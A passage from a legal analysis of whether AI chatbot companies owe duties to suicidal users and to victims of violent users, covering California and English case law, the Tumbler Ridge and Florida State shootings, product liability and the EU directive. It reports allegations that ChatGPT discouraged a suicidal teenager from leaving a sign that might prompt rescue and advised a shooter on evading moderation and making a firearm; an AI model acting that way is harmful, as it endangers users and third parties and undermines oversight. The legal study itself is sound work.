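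*Nally* is probably OpenAI's best authority. The pastors in that case had met a man face to face and heard that he wanted to die, yet they had no legal duty to protect him, so it is not obvious why a software company should have one. Plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI sells subscriptions, whereas the pastors helped for free and the court did not want to discourage such help. They can also point out that OpenAI decides how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal user, but the court in *Nally* was looking for control over the person, not the conversation.

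Thirty years later, the same court recognised a special relationship that did not involve custody. In *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), the university's mental health staff had treated a student who later stabbed a classmate in a chemistry laboratory, and the classmate sued. The court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in the classroom or during curricular activities. It said that in a special relationship, the plaintiff is typically vulnerable and dependent on the defendant, who has some control over the plaintiff's welfare.

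A teenager who confides in ChatGPT every night may well be vulnerable and dependent. OpenAI would reply that he can close the program at any time, and that *Regents* covers only the parts of student life that a university runs. On that reading, OpenAI might be responsible for what happens in the conversation, but not for protecting him from everything he might do afterwards.

*Regents* was about violence by another student. In *Nguyen v. Mass. Inst. Tech* (2018), a father sued MIT over his son's suicide. Courts had mostly limited the duty to prevent suicide to defendants with custody of the person, such as hospitals and jails, according to Troutman Pepper's *Dissecting the Massachusetts Ruling Recognizing a Duty for Higher Education Institutions*. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court went further because universities are "clearly not bystanders or strangers" to their students.

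The court limited the new duty to cases where a university has actual knowledge that a student attempted suicide while enrolled or shortly before, or that the student has stated plans or intentions to do so. The university must then take reasonable measures. According to George Mason University's page on the case, a university should follow its suicide prevention protocol or, if it has none, contact the officials who can help the student get clinical care. If the student refuses care, it should notify the student's emergency contact.

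The law firm Goodwin (2018) stresses that the court did not create a general duty to prevent suicide. Staff who are not clinicians need not work out that a student is suicidal if he has not said so (*Negligence on the Part of a University or College*). MIT won for this reason. The court found that an assistant dean had no actual knowledge of a recent attempt or a stated plan (passage reproduced in Universal Hub, *MIT not to blame for grad student's suicide, court rules*). The student was 25, lived off campus, saw psychiatrists elsewhere, and had made clear that he wanted to keep his mental health separate from his academic problems.

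Of these cases, *Nguyen* comes closest to helping the Raine family. Adam allegedly named the date he meant to die, which is a stated plan, and the measures the court required are modest enough for a company to copy. But MIT chooses its students and employs deans to look after them, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users it never chose. The requirement of actual knowledge is another obstacle. If a court read it as strictly as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Sulyma*, a plan that Adam typed to ChatGPT and no employee read would not trigger the duty. *Tarasoff* would help the family more on this point because it covers dangers that a therapist should have recognised, but it assumes a professional trained to recognise them.

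### California's two steps

In *Brown*, the Supreme Court of California set out the order in which judges should approach a claim that the defendant failed to protect someone from a third party:

1. The judge decides whether a special relationship, or some other circumstance such as an undertaking, creates a duty to protect.
2. If so, the judge uses the *Rowland* factors to decide whether public policy calls for limiting that duty.

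The order matters because the *Rowland* factors include foreseeability and moral blame, which often favour a plaintiff whose danger the company knew about. The athletes in *Brown* argued that the factors could create a duty by themselves, but the court rejected this. Even with overwhelming evidence that OpenAI foresaw a death, a family would lose a failure-to-protect claim that did not satisfy the first step.

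The claims against the two sports bodies show what can count as control. The Court of Appeal found that USA Taekwondo had a special relationship with the abusive coach because it had registered him, disciplined him and eventually barred him. It found that the Olympic Committee had no such relationship with the coach or the athletes because the committee could only regulate USA Taekwondo. The Supreme Court approved the Court of Appeal's method but expressed no view on whether that court had applied it correctly to either body.

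A court can find a special relationship and still refuse to impose a duty because of the effects it would have. In *Castaneda v. Olsher* (2007), a bystander to a gang shooting at a mobile home park sued his landlord. Landlords have a special relationship with their tenants, but the court refused to make them turn away applicants they believed to be gang members, because they would end up judging people by their race, dress or family. OpenAI could argue that a duty to report dangerous users would similarly lead it to report people with mental illnesses and people who write violent fiction. This is a good reason not to require reports based on crude signs, but it is less persuasive when a trained employee has read the conversation and thinks the threat is real.

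### Undertakings

Someone who has no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help, but the duty extends only as far as the help. The court in *Brown* gave the example of highway patrol officers who helped an injured motorist but did not also have to gather evidence she could use to sue the other driver.

The English case *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* is an example of an undertaking by a defendant that knew of a customer's vulnerability. Graham Calvert, a compulsive gambler, began betting by telephone with the bookmaker William Hill in May 2006. According to New Law Journal's *Law reports* (2009), he asked the company in June to exclude him from telephone betting for six months because of his serious gambling problems, and it agreed. It failed to enforce the exclusion. Olswang's *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* puts his losses in the second half of 2006 at about £2 million.

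The High Court held in *Calvert* that William Hill was not liable merely because it knew that Calvert was a problem gambler. The judge was also not persuaded that the company had assumed responsibility for all problem gamblers by adopting a policy on them. But once it had agreed to exclude Calvert at his request, it had to take reasonable care to do so. It breached that duty but owed no damages, because he would have ruined himself anyway. The Court of Appeal agreed that the duty was to stop him from betting by telephone with William Hill, not from gambling altogether, and that he would probably have placed ruinous bets elsewhere.

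English judges have not settled whether a gambling company owes a duty of care to a customer without such an agreement. Lee Gibson lost over £1.4 million on Betfair's exchange in ten years and argued that the company knew, or ought to have known, that he was a problem gambler. According to Wiggin, the High Court judge called his claim "doubly exceptional" because he wanted protection from his own actions and from a purely financial loss. The Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal without deciding whether Betfair owed him a duty. Birss (2025) explained in *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* that Gibson had hidden his problem, repeatedly said that he was comfortable with his gambling, and shown Betfair that he owned enough property to afford his losses. The High Court judge had also found that identifying a problem gambler from data alone would have been very difficult.

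A suicidal user of a chatbot also wants protection from his own actions, but his injury is physical, so his claim is exceptional in only one of these ways. If a court followed *Calvert*, OpenAI would not owe a duty to every user in crisis just because it has a policy on suicide. Its Trusted Contact feature is different because a woman who names her brother as her contact has asked for a particular kind of protection, and OpenAI has agreed to provide it. She may stop looking for other help because she expects him to be told if things get bad. If a reviewer then carelessly ignored a clear warning, OpenAI could hardly deny that it had taken on the task. But its duty would be limited to what it had offered, which is to review serious signs of self-harm and alert her brother where appropriate.

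### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then six people at Tumbler Ridge's secondary school, and herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to the complaints described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), OpenAI's software had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning". An internal safety team reviewed the conversations and recommended sending them to the police, but the company's leaders vetoed this. She then opened a second account.

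OpenAI does not dispute that it banned the account without telling the police. It said the conversations fell short of its threshold for a referral, which according to Lior requires evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised publicly to the town. The plaintiffs claim that the global affairs team, led by political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision.

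The alleged motive would make a jury angry and could matter a great deal to punitive damages. It does less to establish a duty, because if OpenAI had no duty to call the police, a bad reason for not calling them would not create one.

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, seven victims and family members sued OpenAI in April, and 30 more plaintiffs sued in September, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September, alleging negligence and unsafe product design (TechSpot, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

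OpenAI first argued that the victims had sued in the wrong country. It said that the witnesses and records are in British Columbia and that the province's interest in the tragedy "far outweighs" California's (motions quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Three days after Weichel's report, the province itself chose to sue in California, which seems to weaken the argument about its interest.

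Moving the case to Canada would not necessarily free OpenAI from a duty to act. Canadian law also starts from the rule that there is no duty to rescue. But in *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada recognised that some businesses take on responsibilities to the public, such as a bar's duty to road users whom its drunk customers may injure. The plaintiffs could compare OpenAI to a bar that knows one of its customers is dangerous. The comparison is stronger if ChatGPT made the user more dangerous, as alcohol does to a driver, than if she only told it about her plans.

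OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss the claims because it had no duty to report her. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report on the unredacted motion, lists its main points:

- A chatbot developer does not share the special duty of a psychotherapist, which arises when a patient clearly threatens a specific person.
- ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested more than 500 times that she seek professional help.
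- After a series of safety responses, she complained about the new version of ChatGPT and said that she would switch to other AI tools. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

OpenAI makes the last point in response to an allegation that an update in autumn 2025 made violent material easier for her to obtain. It also says that the plaintiffs have quoted the conversations selectively.

The counts help OpenAI by suggesting that ChatGPT often responded sensibly, but 1,800 refusals also mean that the user made a great many troubling requests, and they do not show what ChatGPT wrote the rest of the time. If many of the refusals came from the second account, the plaintiffs could ask why nobody connected it with a user whom OpenAI had already banned. The full logs could settle some of this. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)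 reports that in early December Judge Jacqueline Corley ordered the release of the conversations in the court filings. OpenAI had cited privacy, the police investigation and a federal law on stored communications. According to IT之家, the judge noted that neither the Canadian police nor any other authority in the province had asked her to seal the material.

If a California court reaches the question of duty, the plaintiffs will struggle to show a special relationship between OpenAI and the victims, most of whom may never have had anything to do with the company. They have a better chance of showing one between OpenAI and the shooter. Like USA Taekwondo, OpenAI had rules for the person it dealt with, and it enforced them by banning her. But barring a coach from competitions keeps him away from the athletes there, whereas closing a ChatGPT account does not keep anyone away from a school. The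 plaintiffs can reply that Poddar's therapist could not control him either, since Poddar was an outpatient, but could still have warned Tarasoff.

The plaintiffs might also argue that by banning Van Rootselaar, OpenAI undertook to protect the public from her. *Calvert* gives this argument little support, because Calvert asked to be excluded, whereas nobody in Tumbler Ridge knew about the ban or could have relied on it. Her second account is more useful to the plaintiffs, as evidence that OpenAI itself supplied ChatGPT again to a user it had decided was too dangerous to have it. They would need to show that reasonable checks would have identified her.

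### The Florida State University shooting

OpenAI can more easily argue that it did not know of the danger in the litigation over Florida State University, where a gunman is accused of killing two people on 17 April 2025. He allegedly had long conversations with ChatGPT about how to use his weapon. One woman is suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting.

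If no employee saw the conversations, OpenAI lacked the actual knowledge that *Nguyen* requires. The plaintiff could still argue that OpenAI should have known, but that argument depends on what the gunman typed. Questions about a weapon are far less revealing than a stated plan to attack a campus, because hunters and crime writers also ask about guns.

The argument that OpenAI could not have known the shooter's plan is a stronger defense to the claim that it should have warned somebody than to the claim that ChatGPT encouraged him. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway applied Florida's zone-of-risk test and thought general knowledge of the product's dangers was enough at the pleading stage. But that case concerned a user of the app, Sewell Setzer, whereas the people shot at the university were strangers to OpenAI.

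### Lior's proposal for a narrow duty

Lior proposes that a company should have a duty to protect or warn only when its system has flagged a user's behaviour and people have reviewed it, beginning with the most serious and credible threats. This duty would cover Tumbler Ridge but perhaps not Florida State. The company might restrict the account, alert the police or, for a suicidal user, tell an emergency contact. Lior draws on *Tarasoff* for the idea that someone who has special knowledge of a serious threat and can address it may have to act.

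Lior thinks the duty is in one respect easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists. A therapist who warns a victim has to break a patient's confidence, whereas AI companies work under much weaker confidentiality rules. Weaker confidentiality removes an obstacle to the duty but is not a reason to impose it. Users may expect more privacy than the law gives them. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations are. They object to human review, which Lior's duty depends on.

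One difficulty Lior considers is that violence is hard to predict, even for trained psychotherapists, and the people who review flagged chats are not clinicians. A reviewer can probably tell when someone is writing fiction or joking, but she cannot reliably tell which of two furious people will become violent. A duty of reasonable care would not require her to predict this. If she weighed the evidence sensibly and got it wrong, she would not be negligent, just as a careful doctor who misses a diagnosis may not be. The greater danger is that a company afraid of being sued would report everyone its reviewers were unsure about, and police would then question many harmless people.

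Scale makes this worse, because a therapist sees dozens of patients while a chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users. Lior's limit helps because a company would have to act only on conversations its staff have already read. She also recognises that a broader duty could tempt companies to stop monitoring. The limit helps with privacy too. Lior worries that a broad duty would encourage companies to watch users more closely, and that governments could then collect what the companies found, perhaps in breach of constitutional limits on searches. Under a narrow duty, she expects companies to make conversations inaccessible unless software flags them.

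The limit does not protect victims whom nobody has identified. Poddar named Tarasoff, but much violent talk has no target. Since *Tarasoff*, some courts have asked only whether the victim was foreseeable, while others have required a closer connection. A company can call the police without knowing who the victim will be, but a plaintiff who sues has to show that the company owed her a duty. In its motion, OpenAI relies on the rule that a specific threat triggers a therapist's duty. When the risk is suicide, the company knows who is in danger, because it is the user, but it is less clear whom the company should tell. Lior suggests that even adults may need to designate an emergency contact.

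The proposal also seems to derive a duty from the company's knowledge, but under *Brown* only a relationship or an undertaking can create one. An employee's review proves that the company knew of the danger, not that it owed anyone protection from it. Lior says that the duty applies to someone who bears "a particular responsibility" for the dangerous person, but a court would still have to find that responsibility in the ordinary dealings between a company and its user. *Nally* suggests that this will not be easy in California. A legislature could avoid the problem by creating the duty by statute.

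### When the chatbot has made things worse

The plaintiffs do not need any of this if ChatGPT helped to create the danger. The court in *Brown* said that having no general duty to protect others does not excuse a defendant whose own conduct increased the risk. It told judges to ask whether the defendant's "entire conduct created a risk of harm", not whether the plaintiff is complaining about an act or an omission. For example, a driver who fails to brake has omitted to do something, but he created the risk by driving.

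The defendant can create the risk with words. In *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to find a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to the disc jockey in separate cars forced a man's car off the road, killing him. The Supreme Court of California held that the station owed the man a duty of care because its contest had encouraged the racing. The duty did not require a special relationship between the station and the man.

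Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he wants to die. If it urges him to call a crisis line and he doesn't, he is probably no worse off than if he had never used it, so a complaint that OpenAI should have called someone is about a failure to rescue. If ChatGPT agrees with him that his family would be happier without him, it has made his position worse, and the ordinary duty of care applies.

Many real conversations will fall between these two. ChatGPT might respond kindly for months, never encourage suicide, and gradually take the place of people who would have noticed something was wrong. The claimant in *Tindall* made a similar argument about Mr Kendall, which failed largely because the police neither knew nor ought to have known that he had been warning drivers. Adam Raine's parents have a stronger argument, because ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to leave in view the sign he hoped would make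 someone stop him. If that is accurate, the system discouraged a possible rescue after he had told it what he was hoping for, and it would be strange to describe OpenAI as a mere bystander.

The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases make both kinds of complaint. They say OpenAI should have called the police, and their lawyer Jay Edelson says the chatbot was "helping plan murders". OpenAI's 1,800 refusals are evidence against Edelson's claim, but they do not cancel out any help ChatGPT gave. According to IT之家, the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on avoiding OpenAI's moderation and on making a firearm. If the logs confirm this, the plaintiffs will not have to rely on *Tarasoff*.

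Under the American Law Institute's third Restatement of torts, someone whose conduct has created a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce that harm, even if the conduct was not careless. For example, a motorist who knocks a tree into the road through no fault of their own cannot just drive away. If ChatGPT had made an attack more likely, a jury could ask whether OpenAI should have alerted the police once its staff understood the danger.

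OpenAI could object that this turns one bad reply into a duty to rescue everyone who reads it. That objection has some force if the reply added almost nothing, such as a fact anyone could find in a library, but much less if ChatGPT encouraged a user over many weeks. In a separate opinion in *Brown*, Justice Cuéllar accepted that the line between a bystander and someone who creates a risk can be subtle, and he saw special relationships as a way for courts to avoid drawing it. Without such a relationship, a plaintiff would do well to quote the replies she says increased the danger.

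## Whether a product can be defective because of what it knew about one user

Strict product liability lets a plaintiff avoid much of the argument about duty. A company that sells a defective product can be liable to the user it injures even if it had no special relationship with him and none of its employees had heard of him. This makes it attractive to the families suing OpenAI and Google. But a jury judges a design by its effect on users in general, because every unit has the same design. Ray Barker's loader would have been just as unstable with anybody else at the controls. The families' complaint seems much more personal. Adam Raine's parents say that ChatGPT had months of information about their son and carried on regardless. It is not obvious how a design that OpenAI supplied to hundreds of millions of people could be defective because of what one boy typed.

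If ChatGPT carries on as before when a user says he intends to kill himself, that could be a flaw in its design for everybody, even though most users never encounter it. Similarly, a smoke alarm that detects smoke but never sounds is defective in every house, though only families whose houses catch fire suffer. A family that loses its home is complaining about a design flaw that the smoke exposed.

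### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability applies to products, not services. If a hairdresser burns a customer's scalp, the customer normally has to prove carelessness. The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. It also counts other things, such as electricity, as products when their distribution and use are similar enough.

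Ayanian notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings, according to the National Law Review, but the coordinated proceeding has "Product Liability" in its name. Neither label should decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

Chatbots raise a further difficulty because they produce words, and courts do not usually treat words as products. In one federal case, people became ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms to decide which ones to pick. The appeals court held that the physical book might be a product but the information in it was not.

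In *Garcia*, Character.AI argued that its app was a service. Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida separated Megan Garcia's allegations into two groups. Some concerned content, such as sexual conversations and characters' remarks about suicide. Others concerned the app's design: it did not confirm users' ages, it had no way to report problems, users could not exclude indecent material, and its characters imitated human mannerisms. The judge drew on a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver. The court in that case treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from ideas it expressed. Judge Conway held that Character.AI's app was likewise a product, but only so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

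The judge accepted that the conversations may have harmed Sewell Setzer, but reasoned that they were possible only because of the alleged design defects. This reasoning could apply to anything a chatbot writes, since its design is always partly responsible for its output. Goldman calls the distinction between app defects and ideas illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He thinks intangible things should never count as products.

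Some allegations fall clearly on one side of the line, though Goldman is right that it is blurred. One way to sort them is to ask whether the plaintiff can describe the defect without quoting a reply. The Raines can allege that software scored 23 of Adam's messages above 90% for self-harm and that the scores did not change how ChatGPT behaved. The alleged defect is a missing connection between two parts of a system, like the alarm that detects smoke but stays silent. Their complaint about the "escape hatch" reply concerns what ChatGPT wrote, and *Garcia* gives it less support.

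Nineteen months before *Garcia*, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court reached the opposite result in *Social Media Cases* (2023). Young people alleged that they had become addicted to Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Judge Kuhl dismissed all four of their product claims, including two for failure to warn, and allowed their negligence claim to proceed.

She accepted, as she had to at that stage, that each platform ran the same algorithm for everyone. But the algorithm studied each user and tailored what that user saw, so users had different experiences. She wrote that both tests for a design defect assume that a product is "a static thing". Everyone knows what a lawnmower is for, but people use social media for different purposes. A grandmother may want pictures of her grandchildren, a business may want customers, and a child may want videos of puppies.

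Judge Kuhl also thought product liability was a poor fit because it was developed to solve problems these plaintiffs did not have. It let consumers sue manufacturers they had no contract with, without having to prove carelessness over defects the manufacturer might not have noticed. Social media companies deal with their users directly, and these plaintiffs alleged that the companies had built in the harmful features on purpose. She preferred to ask whether the companies had behaved carelessly.

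If a platform is not a product because it adapts to each user, ChatGPT is even more like a service than Instagram is. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google made a similar argument about Gemini in May, when it asked a court in San Jose to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide. Google argued in part that a chatbot's dynamic outputs are not suitable targets for product liability. This argument could hurt Google in a negligence claim. If Gemini adapts so closely to each user, a jury may wonder why it did not adapt to a man whose account Google's software had allegedly flagged 38 times.

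Judge Kuhl's reasoning is also less convincing for chatbots than for social media. Her plaintiffs described deliberate features, but a chatbot's tendency to agree with a despairing user after months of conversation may be unintended and unnoticed by anyone at the company. In a passage quoted by the National Law Review, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that developers do not know precisely why a model produces certain words. Strict liability was meant for hidden defects of this kind. People want many different things from a chatbot, but they can agree on a few, and both the grandmother and the business owner would be surprised if it ignored a statement that someone was about to kill himself.

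Trial courts remain divided over whether apps are products. Sanchez (2026) explains in *Are Apps Products?* that the federal court handling many of the social media suits tried to simplify the question by looking at each function of an app separately. In 2023 it decided that some functions were similar enough to tangible property to support a product claim, and the court in *Garcia* took much the same approach.

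Looking at a product's functions helps only plaintiffs who identify which function failed. In February 2025, Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi dismissed parents' product claims against YouTube and TikTok in *Bogard v. TikTok*. According to the law firm Dechert, she ruled that the parents had not clearly identified the product or the defect, and that product liability did not cover the companies' content moderation processes. AI Law Wiki lists her as the judge assigned to the Gavalas case. If Jonathan Gavalas's father argues that Google's staff should have reviewed the flags, his claim will be close to the kind she rejected. He would do better to argue that Gemini itself should have behaved differently after the software flagged the account.

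A plaintiff can win without settling any of this. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. The article still urges California to treat such features as products, which would help plaintiffs. If the judge in the coordinated ChatGPT cases follows Judge Kuhl, the Raines will have to prove that OpenAI was careless, and they won't be able to use the rule from *Barker* that makes the manufacturer justify its design.

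Without strict liability, plaintiffs would also find it harder to hold other companies in the supply chain liable. Judge Conway allowed Garcia to argue that Google was strictly liable as the maker of a component, the language model behind Character.AI. Goldman worries that on this reasoning, anyone who supplies a model for another company's chatbot could be liable for any harm the chatbot causes. The supplier may never receive a message from the user, which would help it defend against a negligence claim but not a strict liability claim.

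As of August 2026, no US appeals court had decided whether a generated answer is a product, according to scenarica, in *the warning label*, a commercial newsletter. Until one does, rulings on this question will depend heavily on the trial judge.

### Applying the two tests to one defect

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he loves astronomy, and it brings up the planets when he returns weeks later. One evening he tells it that he intends to kill himself. It replies kindly, and the next day it greets him with news of a comet. The system has stored his statement about suicide, but it answers his later questions exactly as it would have before he made it.

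Under the consumer-expectations test, a chatbot's design is defective if the chatbot was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The Raines rely partly on this test. Confiding in a chatbot is a foreseeable use, since OpenAI has counted the people who do it. The chatbot's memory also helps the plaintiff, because it affects what users expect. A man who sees that a chatbot remembers his favourite planet will naturally assume that it also remembers he is suicidal.

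The company could reply that ordinary consumers do not know how safe a language model should be. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the Supreme Court of California reserved the consumer-expectations test for cases in which everyday experience is enough to show that a design falls below minimum safety. This reply is strong if the plaintiff argues that the chatbot should have inferred a danger from weeks of gloomy remarks, because jurors would need experts to tell them what software can detect. It is weaker if the user stated his intention outright.

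Under the risk-utility test, which California courts call the risk-benefit test, whether a design is defective depends on whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Suppose the chatbot has a careful mode that leaves out small talk, mentions a crisis line and takes the disclosure into account in later chats. The company has to choose who gets it. In the earlier example of one million users, the less accurate software correctly flags 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk and wrongly flags 9,985 others. Suppose the careful mode is worth $500 to each person at risk and causes $5 worth of irritation and lost usefulness for everyone who receives it. These figures are illustrative.

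| Design | Benefit to people at risk | Cost to everyone who receives it | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Careful mode for all users | $750,000 | $5,000,000 | −$4,250,000 |
| Careful mode after a flag | $675,000 | About $57,000 | About $618,000 |

Product law requires comparing designs across all one million users, and the best design is still the one that treats a man differently once he has said he is suicidal. I think this answers the puzzle.

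The design was defective before the man disclosed anything, and his disclosure helps to prove that the defect injured him.

On this view, a company cannot defeat a claim over design by arguing that it does not know what only its software has processed. The jury needs to find only that the information reached the system and that a better design would have used it.

The plaintiff has to prove that the design as a whole is defective, and one terrible conversation may not be enough, because the same message can produce different replies on different occasions. scenarica argues that these cases will therefore depend on how often a chatbot responds badly across thousands of comparable conversations, and that a low rate could be a strong defence, possibly a complete one. That seems too generous to the company. If 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning, a failure rate of 1% would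 affect 12,000 of them, and a jury could still find the design defective if the company could have halved that number at little cost. OpenAI's published score of 73.5% for GPT-4o in longer exchanges implies a failure rate of about one in four on that test, which would be much harder to defend.

### What alternative design the plaintiff must offer

In Texas courts and under the 1998 Restatement, the plaintiff is expected to identify a safer design. Even in California, where the manufacturer has to justify its design, a plaintiff who cannot describe a better one will probably struggle to persuade a jury. The social media plaintiffs listed 22 alternatives, including parental controls and limits on session length.

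Plaintiffs suing chatbot companies have proposed alternative designs that strictly refuse to discuss self-harm or automatically disengage in a crisis, according to Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026). The firm, writing from the defendants' side, expects design claims to depend on evidence that such alternatives were feasible. Feasibility is probably the easier part to prove, because in 2022 OpenAI allegedly programmed ChatGPT to refuse, but it is less clear that refusing is safer. Under the Restatement, an alternative that would have saved the plaintiff is inadequate if it creates equal or greater dangers for others, and cutting off suicidal users might do so.

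A narrower alternative would be more persuasive. After an explicit disclosure, the chatbot could keep talking but stop encouraging the user to stay in the conversation, keep a record of the danger for later chats, and stop treating his next ambiguous question as innocent. The plaintiff would still need evidence, probably from experts, that this works better than what the company did.

The National Law Review raises the more technical objection that the usual argument about alternative designs may not suit a language model, because no particular line of code produces a particular reply. Nobody can point to the part of a model that made it agree with Adam Raine in the way an engineer can point to the missing stabilisers on a loader.

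This objection matters less if the alternative design is outside the model. A company can add software that detects a disclosure and then gives the model different instructions, without knowing why the model produces particular words. The Raines' point about song lyrics helps them here, because OpenAI was allegedly already using software to block requests for lyrics.

As scenarica points out, a company that publishes a better safety score for a new version of its chatbot helps to prove that a safer design was feasible. The test results for OpenAI's safety summaries are an example. But OpenAI announced the summaries in 2026, and a plaintiff would have to show that the company could have built them before the injury. California courts allow juries in strict liability cases to hear about later improvements, whereas federal courts generally exclude this evidence as proof of a defect but may admit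 it if the company disputes feasibility.

### Allergic and unusually sensitive users

An older rule in product law covers people who are allergic to an otherwise safe product. Under comment j to section 402A of the American Law Institute's second Restatement of torts, published in 1965, a seller may assume that people with common allergies, such as those to eggs or strawberries, know about them. The seller must warn about an ingredient if a substantial number of people are allergic to it and consumers either don't generally know of the danger or wouldn't expect to find the ingredient in the product. This duty applies only if the seller knew of the ingredient and its danger, or could have found out with reasonable skill and foresight.

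The 1998 Restatement keeps most of this rule in comment k to section 2. It gives no figure for a "substantial" number, but the plaintiff must usually show that she is not the only person with the sensitivity. The more severe the harm, the smaller the number can be. A maker probably need not warn about an ingredient that gives one person in 100,000 a mild rash, but a court may well require a warning if the reaction is fatal.

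On these principles, suicidal users could count as a substantial number even at 0.15%, because the harm is so grave. The woman with photosensitive epilepsy could make a similar argument. She knows about her condition but does not know that the animation flashes until she plays it, so she is like someone with a strawberry allergy who finds strawberries in a food that nobody would expect to contain them.

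The requirement of a substantial number makes sense for a printed label because every buyer sees the same one. If it lists every rare sensitivity, people will stop reading it and miss the warnings that matter to them. A maker who sells through shops also doesn't know which buyer has the allergy. A chatbot that has stored the woman's condition can put a one-sentence warning above her animation that only she sees. Other users have nothing more to read, so it should not matter how many of them share her condition.

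Courts could therefore drop the numerical requirement when a product can identify the sensitive user, and keep the rest of the rule. A company would still not have to warn about a danger that science had not discovered or that the user already understood. The Illinois court in *Happel* similarly required a pharmacy to warn one customer about a known allergy, but that was a negligence case about what the pharmacy knew. Extending the idea to strict liability would be new, and a judge may prefer to leave such cases to negligence law, which already considers what a company knows about an individual.

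Even warnings tailored to one user can lose their effect. If the chatbot mentions epilepsy every time the woman asks for a picture, she will soon ignore the warning. It has to appear when an animation could trigger a seizure, so the system must check the animation as well as remember her condition. Arnold & Porter similarly advises AI companies to consider giving warnings at moments of heightened risk and repeating them during long sessions, and notes that failure-to-warn claims often depend on the timing and visibility of warnings.

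A general disclaimer does much less to warn a particular user. When Scott Winters sued, OpenAI responded that under its terms, users should not rely on ChatGPT as their sole source of medical guidance, according to scenarica. That instruction is the same for a man with a cold as for a man who has just collapsed during a sermon, and it includes no guidance on when to go to hospital.

Warnings are a poor way to protect suicidal users because they depend on the user wanting to protect himself. The woman with epilepsy can heed a warning and not play the animation, but a man who wants to die may not want to protect himself. Telling him that long conversations with a chatbot could worsen his depression might achieve very little. The 1998 Restatement generally does not let a manufacturer rely on a warning when it could reasonably have adopted a safer design, so his family has a better claim over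 how the chatbot behaved than over a missing warning.

Someone other than the user may be able to act on a warning. In *Garcia*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed the failure-to-warn claim because Megan Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known of its dangers. Goldman questions whether she would have seen a warning, since her son, not she, used the app. She might well have missed a notice inside the app, but a warning to parents when a child opens an account would not have that problem.

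### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has settled by legislation some questions that American judges still dispute. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985 and requires member states to change their national laws. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, so OpenAI could not avoid the directive by calling ChatGPT a service.

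The directive may still not cover a chatbot's words, because its recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could cite this decision if a user complains about one piece of bad advice. The decision would be less useful against a complaint that the software did not react when a user disclosed suicidal intent, because that complaint concerns how the software works.

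A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The recitals explain that the test is what the public at large may expect, not any particular person. European plaintiffs therefore face the same problem as the Raines, and the answer about the smoke alarm should work for them too, because the public is entitled to expect a chatbot to respond sensibly when anyone discloses a serious danger.

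Courts must also consider the specific needs of the group for whom the product is intended. This should help a plaintiff who used an app marketed to people with anxiety or epilepsy, because the company intended the app for people with those conditions. It helps less in a claim over a general-purpose chatbot, which is intended for almost everyone. A plaintiff could argue that a service open to teenagers must meet teenagers' needs, but it would be hard to argue that a company intended its chatbot for people in a suicidal crisis merely because some of them use it.

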